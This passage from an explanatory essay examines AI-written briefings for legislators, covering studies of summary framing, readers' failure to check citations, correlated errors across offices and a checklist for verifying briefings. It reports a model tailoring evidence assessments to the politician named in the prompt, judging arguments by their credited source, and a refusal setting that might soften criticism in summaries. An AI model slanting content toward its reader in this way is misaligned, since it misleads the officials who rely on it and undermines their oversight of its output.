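These are modest effects. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.23 means about 59% of people who read the harms summary, rather than 50%, were less supportive of the policy than the middle person in the control group. Such a shift could matter in a close vote, though it usually won't reverse an individual reader's opinion.

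Harms and benefits did not differ significantly in persuasiveness on any of the outcomes, although harms look more persuasive in the table. The summaries took a side throughout, so a single loaded word such as "polluters" in an otherwise accurate page would probably have a smaller effect. How much smaller can't be estimated from this experiment.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 American adults product descriptions from Amazon, followed by an AI summary of the reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order. For some products, they reversed the summary's tone but kept its structure, so that praise for a camera's autofocus became a complaint. Participants' opinions moved toward whichever source they saw first. The summary had more influence when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position.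 Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

Buying garbage bags for a friend is very different from voting on a bill, but the result suggests that reading the original is worthwhile even late, and that readers are poor judges of whether a summary has influenced them.

### Whether readers check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. The questions had objective answers, which are easier to check against a source than whether a phrase like "cracks down" is fair.

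In *AI-Voyager*, the study closest to policy work, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) watched 24 people explore two real bills on AI, one from New York and one from North Carolina. Each person read a bill for three minutes and then questioned an AI assistant about it for nine. Every answer had citations that opened the cited passage, and the researchers had shown participants how to open one.

Participants trusted the answers more because they had citations, but rarely opened the citations to check a claim. One praised citations as a way to "cross-check and cross-verify" but admitted checking none. The participants were volunteers aged 18 to 24 with nothing at stake, and one said they would be more careful if their voice had a real impact. Gaikwad and colleagues recommend showing the cited passage beside each claim, so that readers can check it without clicking. The table for clause 4 does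 this with its column of supporting words.

Larger surveys of the public suggest the same thing. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users in a British study by the pollster Ipsos said they would click at least one media link in an answer. Publishers who lose traffic to chatbots launched the study, and people may not do what they say in a survey. The BBC's audience research, published alongside the EBU study in October 2025, found that just over a third of British adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. Both findings concern news, and a tax official reading about tax law may be more sceptical or may have less time.

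General warnings about AI probably don't help much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomized trial whose title gives the result: "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". Warnings attached to a particular answer may work better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which telling people how uncertain the model was helped them spot unreliable advice and rely on it less. This suggests that "the clause doesn't specify whether this covers the whole company" would help readers of a briefing more than a general footer about AI.

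None of these experiments tested legislators or their staff, and none measured whether readers notice an unstated motive or a missing speaker.

### The case for using them anyway

Members of the current Congress have introduced more than 15,000 bills, according to Legis1, and the CRS backlog consists mostly of bills that never reach the floor. An office that wants to know about one of these bills today may have to choose between a chatbot, a lobbyist's one-page handout and the bill's title. A summary with one wrong verb can be better than those alternatives. In the COSAC survey, 24 of the 33 parliaments or chambers that answered had seen AI save time in drafting or research, although 26 named accuracy or reliability as a main challenge.

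AI can also find provisions that people overlook. Maryland's tool compares each new bill with profiles of state agencies and sends more than 120 agencies and teams a daily list. Apolitical reports that the tool can find a duty deep in a bill that a keyword search or synopsis might miss. The agency still has to read the bill, so a false alarm does little harm.

Human briefings have a slant too. Party staff write for their party, and an aide who has worked on housing for ten years has opinions about landlords. A legislator usually knows an aide's slant and can allow for it. A chatbot's slant is harder to know and may change with the next update.

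### Many offices, few models

Suppose 100 offices each have a 10% chance of misreading a clause. If their mistakes are independent, about ten offices will get it wrong, and the chance that more than half do is practically zero. The other 90 or so can correct them in committee. If all 100 copy the reading of one model that also has a 10% chance of error, the average number of wrong offices is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that every office is wrong and none can correct the mistake.

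Real offices fall somewhere between these extremes. They use different products and prompts, and some of their staff read the bill. But models tend to keep similar points when they shorten a text. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) also found that several models framed the news more than human-written summaries did, even on science and public health. AlgorithmWatch warns that agreement among officials may only mean that they asked a chatbot similar questions.

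The House's version of Copilot has one known shared setting, which makes it refuse to criticize parties or politicians. This is sensible for an official tool, but if the setting also softened the criticism in a summary of a minority report, every office using Copilot would get the softer version. There appears to be no published test of this effect.

A shared source isn't a problem in itself. CRS also gives every office the same summary, but that summary is public, so one reader who spots a mistake can get it fixed for everyone. Chatbot summaries are private and worded differently each time, so a mistake that appears in many of them is hard to see.

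A model's answer can also vary with the office it is written for. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to help two German politicians prepare for a hearing on AI regulation and to identify what the evidence most strongly supported. The answer for Saskia Esken of the center-left SPD favored strong regulation, while the one for Friedrich Merz of the center-right CDU favored caution about regulation, both with medium confidence. The requests also stated different worries, which may explain the different answers. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes often had no such effect.

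A second test changed only the source credited in the prompt. The model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was credited to a university's economic institute and 0.58 when it was credited to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. A person might rate the argument higher when it comes from the foundation, because an argument that persuades an opponent is often a good one. Human readers need the speaker's name, but keeping it can also affect how a model judges the claim. This is another reason to ask for the report before asking for any assessment.

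### A routine for reading a briefing

A legislator can't check every sentence of every briefing, so these steps concentrate on the sentences that matter. They should take about ten minutes for a two-page note.

1. Before reading the note, read the one or two provisions that the decision depends on. If there isn't time, read them afterward, which still helps.
2. Mark each sentence that would change your decision if it were false, and each one you plan to repeat in public.
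3. Trace the marked sentences to the source. Start with any that give a purpose, a cause or a forecast, or that mention unnamed critics.
4. Read the full provision whenever a marked sentence says what someone must, may or can't do, or when the text has changed since the date on the note.
5. Ask the author about anything you can't trace, and leave it out of the speech until you get an answer.

Suppose a legislator has to vote on extending the exemption in the emissions law and receives this invented note:

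> The law requires annual emissions reports. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are exempt until 2029. The Agency consulted operators and residents. Reporting will drive investment in cleaner equipment.

| Sentence | Trace it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports | Yes, it states a duty | Clause 4 says "may require", so the exemption matters only if the Agency uses its power |
| Exemption | Yes, the vote is about it | The date and number match, but the clause says "operator", which may not mean the whole firm |
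| Consultation | No, the vote doesn't depend on it | Not checked |
| Investment | Yes, it is a forecast | The Minister's expectation, with no evidence given |

The legislator now knows that the benefit is one politician's hope and that the number of exempt firms depends on an undefined word. Both facts are worth raising in the debate, though they aren't enough to decide the vote.

The author should be able to answer a few questions without much preparation:

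- Which version of the text did you use?
- Did a model write any of this, and what exactly did you ask it?
- Did the prompt mention me, my party or my position? If so, what happens when you take that out?
- Which sentences did you compare with the source yourself?
- What did you leave out that the other side would have included?

"I checked it" is a poor answer to the fourth question because it could mean anything from reading clause 4 to correcting punctuation. AlgorithmWatch found that official guidance is often similarly vague, calling for human oversight without explaining what the human should do.

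The person who sends the note should sign it and answer for every sentence, including those a model wrote. Switzerland's federal AI competence network takes this position and requires officials to be able to justify any decision based on generative AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office is stricter. Her staff may use AI to streamline their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches, and the office makes unannounced spot checks.

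The legislator is still responsible for the speech or the vote. If the investment never arrives, voters who heard the promise won't excuse the legislator for relying on a briefing, and they will be even less forgiving if the legislator relied on a chatbot.
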